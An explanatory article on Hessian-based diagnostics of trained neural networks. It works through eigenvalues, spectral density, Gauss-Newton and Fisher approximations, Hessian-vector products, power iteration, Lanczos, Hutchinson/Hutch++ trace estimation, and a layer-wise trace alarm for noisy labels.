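# Hessian-based diagnostics of trained neural networks: what spectral density, top eigenvalues and trace estimates reveal

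## What is the Hessian of a neural network, and what does it measure?

The Hessian of a neural network is the matrix of second derivatives of the network's loss with respect to its weights. It describes how the loss curves around a given setting of the weights, including which small changes raise the loss, which leave it unchanged, and how quickly it rises. *How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (Singh, Monzio Compagnoni and Orvieto, 2026) lists the Hessian's main uses as studying the loss landscape (the loss pictured as a surface over all possible weights), studying the course of training, designing measures of generalisation, and building learning algorithms that use second derivatives. Much of the interest in the Hessian comes from the hope that the shape of the loss near a trained network reveals something about the network itself, such as how well it will perform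 on unseen data. Researchers still dispute how far that hope is justified.

### From slope to curvature

A neural network turns an input $x$ into an output $f(x,w)$ using a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights $w=(w_1,\dots,w_n)$. A loss function $\ell$ scores each output against the correct answer $y$, with lower scores better. Training tries to reduce the average score over $m$ examples:

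$$L(w)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(f(x_i,w),\,y_i\big).$$

The two most common choices of $\ell$ are squared error for numerical targets and cross-entropy for classification. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class.

With a single weight, $L$ is a curve. Its first derivative is the slope, and its second derivative is the rate at which the slope changes. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, and the second derivative distinguishes a narrow valley from a wide one. With $n$ weights there are $n$ slopes, and together they form the gradient $g$. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step against $g$. The second derivatives need a square table, because the slope along one weight can change when any other weight moves. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is

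$$H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j},$$

and this table is the Hessian $H$. Wherever the loss is smooth, the order of differentiation makes no difference, so $H$ is symmetric.

Taylor's theorem says what the table is good for. If $\Delta$ is a small change to the weights, then

$$L(w+\Delta)\approx L(w)+g^{\top}\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta.$$

At a point where the gradient is zero, the middle term drops out, and the Hessian alone determines how much a small change in the parameters changes the loss. Real training only gets close to such a point. Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) observed in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* that the gradients of their trained networks were small but above machine precision. Using the Hessian alone is therefore an approximation, because it ignores both the remaining gradient and all terms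 beyond second order in $\Delta$.

### Eigenvalues as statements about directions

Most directions in weight space mix several curvatures together. A few do not. An eigenvector of $H$ is a direction $v$ that the matrix only stretches, $Hv=\lambda v$, and the stretching factor $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A step of length $t$ along a unit eigenvector, starting where the gradient is zero, changes the loss by about $\tfrac12\lambda t^2$. A symmetric matrix with $n$ rows has $n$ mutually perpendicular eigenvectors, so any step splits into components $c_1,\dots,c_n$ along them, and the costs simply add:

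$$\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}H\Delta=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i c_i^2.$$

At a point where the gradient is zero, the loss rises in both directions along an eigenvector of the Hessian if its eigenvalue is positive, and falls in both directions if it is negative. If the eigenvalue is zero, the loss is flat to second order, and higher-order terms determine whether it rises, falls or stays constant. The point is a local minimum if every eigenvalue is positive, and a saddle point if some are negative and the rest positive. Trained networks fit these categories poorly. Sagun and colleagues found that most eigenvalues were close to zero and that a few negative ones persisted after training had stopped making progress, though these were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones.

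The trace is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Under the quadratic approximation, adding independent zero-mean noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every weight raises the loss by $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$ on average. Dividing the trace by the number of weights $n$ gives the average curvature over all directions.

The spectral density keeps the whole list of eigenvalues instead of a total. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019), in *PyHessian*, a software package for measuring Hessians, write it as

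$$\phi(t)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta(t-\lambda_i),$$

where $\delta$ is a spike of unit area. This is a histogram with infinitely narrow bars, and in practice researchers draw a smoothed version. The area under it between two values is the share of eigenvectors whose curvature lies in that range.

### A network with two weights

All of this fits in a network small enough to work out by hand. Let the network compute $w_2w_1x$, and train it on the single pair $x=1$, $y=1$ with the loss $L=\tfrac12(w_1w_2-1)^2$. Its gradient and Hessian are

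$$g=(w_1w_2-1)\begin{pmatrix}w_2\\ w_1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
H=\begin{pmatrix}w_2^2 & 2w_1w_2-1\\ 2w_1w_2-1 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $(w_1,w_2)=(1,1)$ the network fits its example exactly, the gradient is zero, and

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying this matrix by $(1,1)$ gives $(2,2)$, so $(1,1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. Multiplying it by $(1,-1)$ gives $(0,0)$, so $(1,-1)$ is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0. The trace is 2, which is both the sum of the diagonal entries, $1+1$, and the sum of the eigenvalues, $2+0$. The spectral density has half its mass at 2 and half at 0.

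Raising both weights by 0.1 makes the product 1.21 and the loss about 0.022, close to the quadratic prediction of 0.02. Raising one by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 makes the product 0.99 and the loss 0.00005. The two steps are equally long, but the first raises the loss 441 times as much.

The reason lies in the function that the network computes. Along the flat direction the output is

$$(1+\varepsilon)(1-\varepsilon)\,x=(1-\varepsilon^2)\,x.$$

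The term in $\varepsilon$ vanishes because the gain in one weight offsets the loss in the other, so the function does not change to first order. The loss is $\tfrac12\varepsilon^4$, so its second derivative in this direction is zero at the minimum. This flat direction is tangent to a curve of solutions with zero loss. *Product-Stability* (2026), a convergence analysis of gradient descent on models of this type, places the minima along a hyperbola, here $w_1w_2=1$. The network computes the same function everywhere on that curve, but the Hessian varies along it.

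Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetries, flat minima, and the conserved quantities of gradient flow*, trained a two-layer linear network with 750 weights and found that about 700 of the Hessian's eigenvalues had magnitude below 0.001. This is about the number expected, because the network's output depends only on the product of the two layers' weight matrices, which has 50 entries. That leaves 700 directions in which the weights can change without changing the function to first order.

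The point $(0,0)$ shows the other kind of behaviour. There the gradient is also zero, but the network outputs 0 instead of 1, and the Hessian is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalue $-1$ along $(1,1)$ and $+1$ along $(1,-1)$. This is a saddle point. Raising both weights together lowers the loss, as one would expect, since it moves the product towards 1.

### The Gauss-Newton matrix and what it leaves out

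Flat directions and negative eigenvalues have different origins, and the chain rule separates them. Take one training example and a network with a single output $f(w)$. The gradient of its loss is $\ell'(f)\,\nabla f$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Differentiating this product once more produces two terms, and averaging over the examples gives

$$H=\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i \ell_i''\,\nabla f_i\,\nabla f_i^{\top}}_{G}\;+\;\underbrace{\frac1m\sum_i \ell_i'\,\nabla^2 f_i}_{R}.$$

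The first term, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It contains the curvature that comes from the loss, with the network approximated as linear in its weights. The second, $R$, is the residual term, which contains the curvature of the network itself. For a network with several outputs, $\nabla f_i$ becomes the matrix of first derivatives of all the outputs, $\ell_i''$ becomes a small matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $R$ gains a sum over outputs.

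For the usual losses $\ell''$ is never negative, so for any direction $v$

$$v^{\top}Gv=\frac1m\sum_i \ell_i''\,(\nabla f_i\cdot v)^2\;\ge\;0.$$

$G$ therefore has no negative eigenvalues, and any negative curvature in the Hessian must come from $R$. The formula also explains the flat direction in the example. With squared error, where $\ell''=1$, it gives zero exactly when $\nabla f_i\cdot v=0$ for every training example, so that no training output changes to first order along $v$. At $(1,1)$ the output's gradient is $(1,1)$, which is perpendicular to the flat direction $(1,-1)$. At $(0,0)$ the output's gradient is zero, so $G$ is zero and the Hessian equals $R$.

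The term $R$ vanishes if the outputs are linear in the weights, because then $\nabla^2 f_i=0$, or if every $\ell_i'$ is zero, which for squared error means a perfect fit. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference between $H$ and $G$ in terms of the size of the $\ell_i'$, so $G$ approximates $H$ better as the errors shrink. *Depth, Not Data* (2026), a study of deep linear networks, uses the same fact to infer the structure of the full Hessian from $G$ alone. It calls $G$ the outer-product Hessian and $R$ the functional Hessian.

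A perfect fit makes the residual term $R$ vanish, but $R$ can also vanish without one, because the terms for individual examples can cancel. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) finds that for a chain of single weights, $w_m\cdots w_1x$, under squared error, the Hessian at a global minimum has only one nonzero eigenvalue even when the data are noisy. In that model every $\nabla^2 f_i$ is the same matrix multiplied by $x_i$, and the least-squares condition makes the errors weighted by $x_i$ sum to zero, so $R$ vanishes. For general networks, Sagun and colleagues drop $R$ near a minimum by assuming that $\ell_i'$ and $\nabla^2 f_i$ are uncorrelated across examples, which a small average gradient does not guarantee.

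The derivative of cross-entropy reaches zero only in the limit of complete confidence, where its second derivative also reaches zero. For a two-class network with one output that assigns probability $p$ to the correct class, $\ell'$ has size $1-p$ and $\ell''$ equals $p(1-p)$, so the two shrink at the same rate as $p$ approaches 1. A low cross-entropy loss therefore makes $R$ small in absolute terms, but doesn't by itself make it small compared with $G$.

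### When the Gauss-Newton matrix is the Fisher matrix

Under either of the common losses, a network's output defines a probability distribution over answers: a bell curve centred on the output for squared error, a set of class probabilities for cross-entropy. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how fast that distribution shifts when the weights move. For a small step $\Delta$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is about $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$. In terms of first derivatives,

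$$F=\frac1m\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p(y\mid x_i,w)}\!\left[\nabla\log p(y\mid x_i,w)\,\nabla\log p(y\mid x_i,w)^{\top}\right].$$

The expectation is over labels drawn from the network's own distribution. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) show in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* that $F=G$ for squared error and softmax cross-entropy, up to scaling. The proof works because the second derivative of these losses with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. It is the identity matrix for squared error and $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$ for cross-entropy, where $p$ is the vector of class probabilities. Kunstner and colleagues state the general condition, which covers any exponential-family distribution whose natural parameters are the network's outputs.

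Where $R$ is negligible and $G=F$, the Hessian measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in its weights. The training labels affect it only by influencing the weights that training reached.

The "empirical Fisher", which is easily confused with the Fisher, replaces the expectation over labels with the actual training labels. Kunstner and colleagues argue that it does not generally capture curvature. The two-weight network is an example. At $(1,1)$ the gradient on the only training example is zero, so the empirical Fisher is the zero matrix, while $F$, $G$ and $H$ all equal $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$. Published curvature measurements based on the empirical Fisher may therefore not reflect curvature.

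Researchers often use the Gauss-Newton matrix in place of the Hessian. *Under the Influence* (2026), an evaluation of methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training examples, gives two reasons: the Hessian may have negative eigenvalues, and it is intractably large.

### Three numbers in place of $n^2$

A model with $n$ weights has a Hessian with $n^2$ entries. A network with $10^7$ weights, which is modest by current standards, has a Hessian with $10^{14}$ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each. Computing all the eigenvalues by standard methods takes on the order of $n^3$ operations, or $10^{21}$ for this network. Researchers therefore estimate summaries of the Hessian from its products with chosen vectors, without forming the full matrix.

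Three summaries dominate the literature. The table gives the question that each one answers, with its values for the two-weight network.

| Diagnostic | Question | At (1,1) | At (0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$ | How sharply does the loss curve upwards in its steepest direction? | 2 | 1 |
| Trace | How much does random noise in the weights raise the loss on average? | 2 | 0 |
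| Spectral density | What share of directions is steep, flat or curved downwards? | half at 2, half at 0 | half at 1, half at −1 |

The trace can be zero even where the surface is curved, as at the saddle point, where an upward curve and a downward curve cancel. The largest eigenvalue measures curvature in only one direction. A network with a thousand weights could have one eigenvalue of 10 and 999 zeros, or a thousand eigenvalues of 10. In both cases $\lambda_{\max}$ is 10, but the trace is 10 in the first and 10,000 in the second. Yao and colleagues compute the trace and the density as well because, with millions of weights, the top eigenvalues may not represent the landscape. Papers use the word "sharpness" for several of these quantities, so a claim about sharpness is hard to interpret without knowing which one was measured. In *Product-Stability*, for instance, it means the largest eigenvalue.

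People most often want these numbers to predict the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss or error on new data and on the training data. The Hessian here comes from the training loss alone, so it cannot determine the gap by itself. If the true rule behind the example $x=1$, $y=1$ is $y=x$, the network at $(1,1)$ answers every new input correctly and its gap is zero. If the rule is $y=x^2$, the same network outputs 2 at $x=2$, where the answer is 4, for a loss of 2. The Hessian is identical in both cases. Any link between curvature and generalisation has to come from further facts about the data, the architecture or the way training selects its solutions.

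## How are the largest eigenvalue and the trace computed without writing out the matrix?

Every method in common use relies on the Hessian-vector product, which multiplies the Hessian by a chosen vector. Each product takes a small multiple of the compute needed for a gradient, and a few dozen products often give a usable estimate of the largest eigenvalue or the trace. Recovering the whole matrix this way would take one product per weight, or ten million products for a network with $10^7$ weights.

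### The exact Hessian-vector product

The product $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move along $v$. Pearlmutter (1994), in *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, derived an exact way to compute it, starting from the expansion

$$g(w+rv)=g(w)+r\,Hv+O(r^2).$$

Subtracting the gradients at two points separated by $rv$ and dividing by $r$ approximates $Hv$, but rounding errors make the result inaccurate when $r$ is small. Pearlmutter instead took the limit $r\to0$ analytically, by differentiating every equation of the gradient computation with respect to $r$. The resulting equations give $Hv$ directly.

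PyHessian and many other programs use an equivalent form, which Pearlmutter credits to Paul Werbos:

1. Compute the gradient $g$, keeping the record of the operations that produced it.
2. Take the dot product $g^{\top}v$, which is a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the weights, treating $v$ as a constant.

Step 3 gives the product because its $i$-th entry is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\sum_j g_j v_j=\sum_j H_{ij}v_j=(Hv)_i.$$

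In the two-weight network of the previous section, $g=(w_1w_2-1)(w_2,w_1)$. For $v=(1,1)$, the dot product $g\cdot v$ is $(w_1w_2-1)(w_1+w_2)$. Its derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2(w_1+w_2)+(w_1w_2-1)$, which equals 2 at $(1,1)$. By symmetry, the derivative with respect to $w_2$ is also 2. The resulting vector $(2,2)$ matches the product computed from the full matrix.

The vector $v$ has to stay constant in step 3. Suppose a researcher wants the curvature along the gradient and sets $v=g$. If the program still treats $v$ as a function of the weights, it differentiates $g^{\top}g$ and returns $2Hg$ instead of $Hg$.

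According to Pearlmutter, a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as a gradient, with time and memory proportional to $n$ instead of $n^2$. Measured times are somewhat longer. A benchmark on ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, tested an image classifier (ResNet-34), a vision transformer and the language model BERT. In JAX, a library for automatic differentiation, a product took two to three times as long as a gradient for all three models. In PyTorch, another such library, it took four to five times as long for the vision transformer and BERT, possibly because the benchmark could not use PyTorch's compiler.

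The amount of computation also grows with the amount of data. The loss is an average over examples, so $H$ is too, and one exact Hessian-vector product for the full training loss requires a pass over the whole training set. Many measurements use a sample of the data, so they estimate the Hessian of the loss on that sample.

### Power iteration

Repeated multiplication by $H$ turns almost any vector towards the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. Power iteration exploits this:

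1. Draw a random vector $v_0$ and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute $Hv_t$ and record the estimate $\lambda^{(t)}=v_t^{\top}Hv_t$.
3. Set $v_{t+1}=Hv_t/\lVert Hv_t\rVert$ and return to step 2 until the estimate settles.

To see why it works, write the starting vector as a mixture of unit eigenvectors, $v_0=\sum_i c_iu_i$. After $t$ multiplications,

$$H^tv_0=\sum_i c_i\lambda_i^t u_i .$$

With the eigenvalues ordered so that $|\lambda_1|>|\lambda_2|\ge\dots$, each multiplication shrinks the share of $u_2$ relative to $u_1$ by the factor $|\lambda_2/\lambda_1|$, and the shares of the other eigenvectors by at least as much. Reducing the relative share of $u_2$ at least a hundredfold takes seven steps if the top two eigenvalues are 10 and 5, but 44 if they are 10 and 9. The eigenvalue estimate converges faster than the vector because its error depends on the square of these relative shares.

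The starting vector is random because every fixed vector fails on some matrix, namely one whose top eigenvector is perpendicular to it, as Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*. For example, on the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, a start at $(1,0)$ reaches the top eigenvector in one step, but a start at $(1,-1)$ gives zero. A random Gaussian vector has some overlap with the top eigenvector with probability 1.

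Further eigenvalues come from deflation. Having found $\lambda_1$ and $u_1$, the researcher replaces $H$ with

$$H-\lambda_1u_1u_1^{\top}$$

and starts again. This sets the first eigenvalue to zero and leaves the others alone. It needs no stored matrix either, since multiplying the new matrix by $v$ means computing $Hv$ and subtracting $\lambda_1(u_1^{\top}v)\,u_1$. Errors in the first eigenvector carry over to the later ones, so the early eigenpairs need a tight tolerance.

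#### When the answer has the wrong sign

Power iteration finds the eigenvalue that is largest in absolute value, which may not be $\lambda_{\max}$. For example, if $H=\mathrm{diag}(2,-3)$ and the starting vector is $(1,1)$, repeated multiplication by $H$ gives $(2,-3)$, $(4,9)$ and $(8,-27)$, with the second coordinate growing faster in magnitude. The eigenvalue estimates are $-0.5,\,-1.46,\,-2.18$ and converge to $-3$, although the steepest upward curvature is $\lambda_{\max}=2$.

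Shifting the matrix fixes this. Adding 3 to every diagonal entry gives $H+3I=\mathrm{diag}(5,0)$, where power iteration returns 5. Subtracting the 3 then gives $\lambda_{\max}=2$. In general, if a first run returns a negative number $\mu$, a second run on $H-\mu I$ returns $\lambda_{\max}-\mu$. The shifted product is $Hv-\mu v$, so each step needs no extra Hessian-vector products. The second run can need more steps, because adding the same constant to the two highest eigenvalues moves their ratio closer to 1.

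Two eigenvalues of equal size and opposite sign cause a different failure. At the saddle point $(0,0)$ of the two-weight network, the eigenvalues are $1$ and $-1$. Starting from $(1,0)$, the iteration alternates between $(0,-1)$ and $(1,0)$. The estimate is 0 at every step, so a program that only checked whether it had stopped changing would report 0, which is not an eigenvalue. The residual $\lVert Hv-\lambda v\rVert$ reveals the error because it stays at 1 instead of shrinking to zero. The stopping rule in hessian-eigenthings' *Top-k eigenvalues*, a documentation page for a PyTorch package, therefore requires both a stable estimate and a small residual.

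These problems matter most early in training and near saddle points. In the trained networks that Sagun and colleagues examined, the negative eigenvalues were much smaller in magnitude than the largest positive ones, so power iteration returns $\lambda_{\max}$. The shift is never necessary for the Gauss-Newton matrix because it has no negative eigenvalues.

### Why Lanczos needs fewer products

The Lanczos method uses the information in all the vectors that power iteration computes, not just the latest one. After $t$ steps, it searches the span of $v,Hv,\dots,H^{t-1}v$ for the best approximation to an eigenvector, using a recurrence that the next section explains. That span contains the latest power-iteration vector, so in exact arithmetic the Lanczos estimate of $\lambda_{\max}$ is at least as good as the power-iteration estimate from the same start and the same number of products.

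Lanczos finds both eigenvalues of $H=\mathrm{diag}(2,-3)$ exactly, with the right signs, using two matrix-vector products if the starting vector $v$ lies along $(1,1)$, because $v$ and $Hv$ span the plane. For a large matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a relative gap $\delta$ between the top two, power iteration needs on the order of $1/\delta$ steps and Lanczos on the order of $1/\sqrt\delta$. With a 1% gap, that is roughly 100 steps for power iteration and 10 for Lanczos.

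Lanczos needs more memory than power iteration, because implementations that guard against rounding errors store one vector per step. For a network with $10^7$ weights, 20 steps take 800 megabytes at four bytes per number. The hessian-eigenthings documentation recommends Lanczos almost always, with power iteration kept as a baseline or for models so large that the vectors don't fit in memory. Lanczos is also easy to set up. *Recipe: Hessian eigenvector computation for PyTorch models*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, passes PyTorch's Hessian-vector products to `eigsh`, a ready-made Lanczos routine in the SciPy library.

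The eigenvalues from either method are more reliable than the eigenvectors. Estimating the Hessian from a sample of the data gives $H+E$ instead of $H$, where $E$ is the sampling error. As the tutorial *Trace, density of states, and eigenvalue perturbation* explains, no eigenvalue moves by more than the largest absolute eigenvalue of $E$. The top eigenvectors can rotate by an angle on the order of that bound divided by the gap to the next eigenvalue. An error of 0.1 barely changes an eigenvalue of 10, but if the next eigenvalue is 9.9, the measured eigenvector may be almost arbitrary.

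### The Hutchinson estimator

The trace is the sum of $n$ diagonal entries, and reading them off one at a time would take $n$ products. Random vectors give an estimate from far fewer. Let $v$ be a random vector whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated with each other, so that $\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]=I$. The number $v^{\top}Hv$ is its own trace, and the trace of a product does not change when its factors rotate, so

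$$\mathbb{E}[v^{\top}Hv]=\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{tr}(Hvv^{\top})]=\mathrm{tr}\big(H\,\mathbb{E}[vv^{\top}]\big)=\mathrm{tr}(H).$$

Averaging $v^{\top}Hv$ over $K$ independent vectors gives the Hutchinson estimator. Epperly and colleagues call it the Girard–Hutchinson estimator because Girard proposed the modern form in 1987, two years before Hutchinson's paper.

The usual choice is a vector of random signs, in which every entry is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Because $v_i^2=1$,

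$$v^{\top}Hv=\mathrm{tr}(H)+\sum_{i\neq j}H_{ij}v_iv_j .$$

Each sample is the exact trace plus noise from the off-diagonal entries. For $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$, the vector $(1,1)$ gives 4 and $(1,-1)$ gives 0. Flipping all the signs in a vector doesn't change the sample, so 4 and 0 are equally likely, and their mean is 2, the trace.

#### How many random vectors?

The variance of a single sample depends on the kind of random vector. Write $\lVert H\rVert_F^2$ for the sum of the squares of all the entries of $H$, which equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Then

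$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{signs}}=2\Big(\lVert H\rVert_F^2-\sum_iH_{ii}^2\Big),\qquad \mathrm{Var}_{\text{Gaussian}}=2\lVert H\rVert_F^2 .$$

In the example, $\lVert H\rVert_F^2=4$ and the squared diagonal entries sum to 2, so the variance is 4 for random signs and 8 for Gaussian vectors. With random signs, the estimate is either 4 or 0, each 2 away from the mean, which confirms the variance of 4. Random signs never have a higher variance than Gaussian vectors, and for a diagonal matrix they give the exact trace from a single product. Epperly and colleagues also give the variance for vectors drawn uniformly from a sphere of radius $\sqrt n$. This variance depends only on how far the eigenvalues spread around their mean, and is 2 for this matrix. Epperly and colleagues advise against Gaussian vectors when only the trace is needed.

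Averaging $K$ samples divides the variance by $K$. A typical relative error of $\varepsilon$ therefore requires

$$K=\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)^2}.$$

In the example, an error of 10% requires 100 random-sign vectors or 200 Gaussian ones. An error of 1% requires 10,000 or 20,000, because each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many vectors. For a matrix this small, two products with the coordinate vectors would give the exact trace.

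Large networks may need far fewer random vectors or no fewer, depending on how many eigenvalues contribute to the trace. Suppose $r$ eigenvalues are equal and positive and the rest are zero. Then $\lVert H\rVert_F^2/\mathrm{tr}(H)^2=1/r$, and the estimate requires $2/(r\varepsilon^2)$ Gaussian vectors, or at most that many random sign vectors.

| Equal positive eigenvalues, $r$ | Vectors for 10% error | Vectors for 1% error |
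|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |

The number of weights does not appear in this calculation, so the trace is as hard to estimate for a billion-weight network with one dominant eigenvalue as for a small network with one. This matters in practice because a few outlier eigenvalues often supply most of a trained network's trace. We don't know $r$ before measuring, but the spread of the $K$ samples gives a standard error, and a trace reported without one is hard to compare with another.

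### Hutch++

If a few large eigenvalues cause most of the noise, it makes sense to remove them before sampling. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020), in *Hutch++*, do this by splitting a budget of products into three equal parts:

1. Multiply $H$ by a set of random-sign vectors and build an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the results. Multiplication by $H$ stretches vectors most along the directions with large eigenvalues, so $Q$ roughly captures those directions.
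2. Compute $\mathrm{tr}(Q^{\top}HQ)$ exactly, using one product per column of $Q$.
3. Apply the Hutchinson estimator to what remains, $(I-QQ^{\top})H(I-QQ^{\top})$, and add the two numbers.

Only step 3 contributes error, and the matrix it samples no longer contains most of the large eigenvalues. In the two-weight example, the random vector $(1,1)$ gives a $Q$ in the same direction. Step 2 then returns 2, which is the whole trace, so step 3 has nothing left to estimate. The vector $(1,-1)$ gives zero in step 1, which is one reason to use several vectors.

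For a matrix without negative eigenvalues, the number of products grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Epperly and colleagues give a limit of $5/\varepsilon+7$ products for a version with Gaussian or spherical vectors, which is 57 products for a 10% error and 507 for a 1% error. The corresponding numbers for Gaussian vectors in the worst row of the table are 200 and 20,000.

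The gain depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall off. Meyer and colleagues tested matrices with 5,000 rows whose $i$-th eigenvalue was $i^{-c}$. With $c=2$, the first few eigenvalues dominate and $\lVert H\rVert_F$ is 0.63 times the trace, so the typical error with a hundred Gaussian vectors is about 9%. With $c=0.5$, the ratio is 0.02 and the error is about 0.3%, so removing the top eigenvalues helps little. Hutch++ did much better than the Hutchinson estimator on quickly decaying spectra and essentially no worse on slowly decaying ones. However, it has to store the columns of $Q$, each with one entry per weight, so the plain estimator may be the only one that fits in memory for a very large model.

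XTrace, a later method, avoids dividing the budget by using every random vector both to build the basis and to sample the remainder, then averaging over the possible ways to assign the vectors to these two tasks. In a comparison by Epperly and colleagues on a matrix from quantum physics, XTrace was more accurate than Hutch++ when the eigenvalues decayed quickly, but all the methods performed about equally well when they decayed slowly.

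When the residual term of the Hessian is negligible, first derivatives are enough to estimate the trace. The trace of the Fisher matrix is the average squared length of the gradient of $\log p(y\mid x,w)$, with labels drawn from the network's own distribution. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses an identity of this kind for models with about $10^8$ trainable weights, on the assumption that the model fits its data well. Using the training labels would give the trace of the empirical Fisher instead. The squared length has to be computed separately for each example, because averaging the gradients first gives a different number.

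### The trace of each layer

A single trace hides where in the network the curvature sits. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Stochastic Estimation of the Layer-wise Hessian Trace for Monitoring Neural-network Training*, get a trace for every layer at the cost of one. Cut the random vector $v$ and the product $Hv$ into pieces, one for each layer. For layer $\ell$, the dot product of the two pieces is

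$$v_\ell^{\top}(Hv)_\ell=v_\ell^{\top}H_{\ell\ell}v_\ell+\sum_{k\neq\ell}v_\ell^{\top}H_{\ell k}v_k ,$$

where $H_{\ell k}$ is the block of second derivatives that involve one weight from layer $\ell$ and one from layer $k$. The pieces $v_\ell$ and $v_k$ are independent, so the sum averages to zero, and what is left is the trace of the layer's own block.

In the two-weight network, each weight is a layer. The vector $(1,1)$ gives the product $(2,2)$ and a value of 2 for each layer, while $(1,-1)$ gives the product $(0,0)$ and a value of 0 for each. Averaged over the two vectors, each layer's value is 1, which is the correct diagonal entry.

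In the same example, sharing one random vector across layers increases the variance of each layer's trace estimate. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh apply the random-sign variance formula to each layer's block, and for a block with a single entry the formula gives zero. But the samples jump between 0 and 2, so their variance is 1. The formula holds when each layer has its own random vector. With a shared vector, each other layer $k$ adds $\lVert H_{\ell k}\rVert_F^2$ to the variance of one sample for layer $\ell$, and in this example that term is 1. Layers that interact strongly therefore need more vectors than the published formula implies.

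When a layer reuses its weights, as a convolutional layer does at many positions in an image, the differentiation has to treat the reused weights as one set. Suppose the two weights of the small network are tied, $w_1=w_2=w$. The loss becomes $\tfrac12(w^2-1)^2$, whose second derivative at $w=1$ is 4. Treating the two copies as separate weights and adding their diagonal entries gives only $1+1=2$, because that sum omits the two cross terms.

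#### A test on noisy labels

*Local Properties of Neural Networks Through the Lens of Layer-wise Hessians* (2025) linked the spectra of layer Hessians to overfitting in 111 experiments on 37 datasets. In a 2026 paper, Bolshim and Kugaevskikh built on this idea by using layer traces to warn during training that a network is memorising wrong labels.

They trained ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-11 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, either with clean labels or with labels corrupted before training at a noise level of 25, 40 or 60%. Every 100 training steps, they estimated the traces from ten random vectors on a batch of 128 images. For each of the six combinations of network and dataset, they ran 20 trainings with clean labels and 10 at each noise level, 300 in all.

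The expected trace and its standard deviation at each point in training come from the clean runs. The alarm adds up deviations beyond half a standard deviation in either direction and goes off when the running total passes a threshold. The threshold was set so that a clean run triggers a false alarm once in 1,000 measurements on average. The table gives the mean epoch (pass through the training data) at which the alarm went off.

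| Network and dataset | False alarms in 20 clean runs | 25% noise | 40% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 22.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 21.0 | 12.9 | 3.1 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The alarm detected 179 of the 180 noisy runs and went off in 16 of the 120 clean ones. The false-alarm rate was therefore 13%, close to the 11% expected from the threshold.

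It is less clear that the alarm detects memorisation. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh write that networks do not consistently memorise at 60% noise, yet the alarm flagged all of those runs, mostly within about three epochs. This suggests that the trace responds to wrong labels whether or not the network has learned them. They also left the comparison with simpler signals, such as validation loss and gradient size, to later work, so the experiment does not show that measuring curvature is necessary. The method also needs reference runs trained on clean labels, which someone with a single dataset of doubtful quality may not have.

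Using more random vectors reduces the error of the trace estimate for a given batch, but not the variation between batches. In ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, these two sources of noise were equal at about five to ten vectors, which is why that number is recommended. Beyond that point, using more images helps more than using more vectors.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh put the added training time at no more than 10% for networks of up to 50 million weights. The JAX timings on ICLR Blogposts suggest an increase closer to 10 to 20%. In those timings, each product took as long as the gradient plus one to two more gradient computations, and the scheme computes ten products every hundred training steps.

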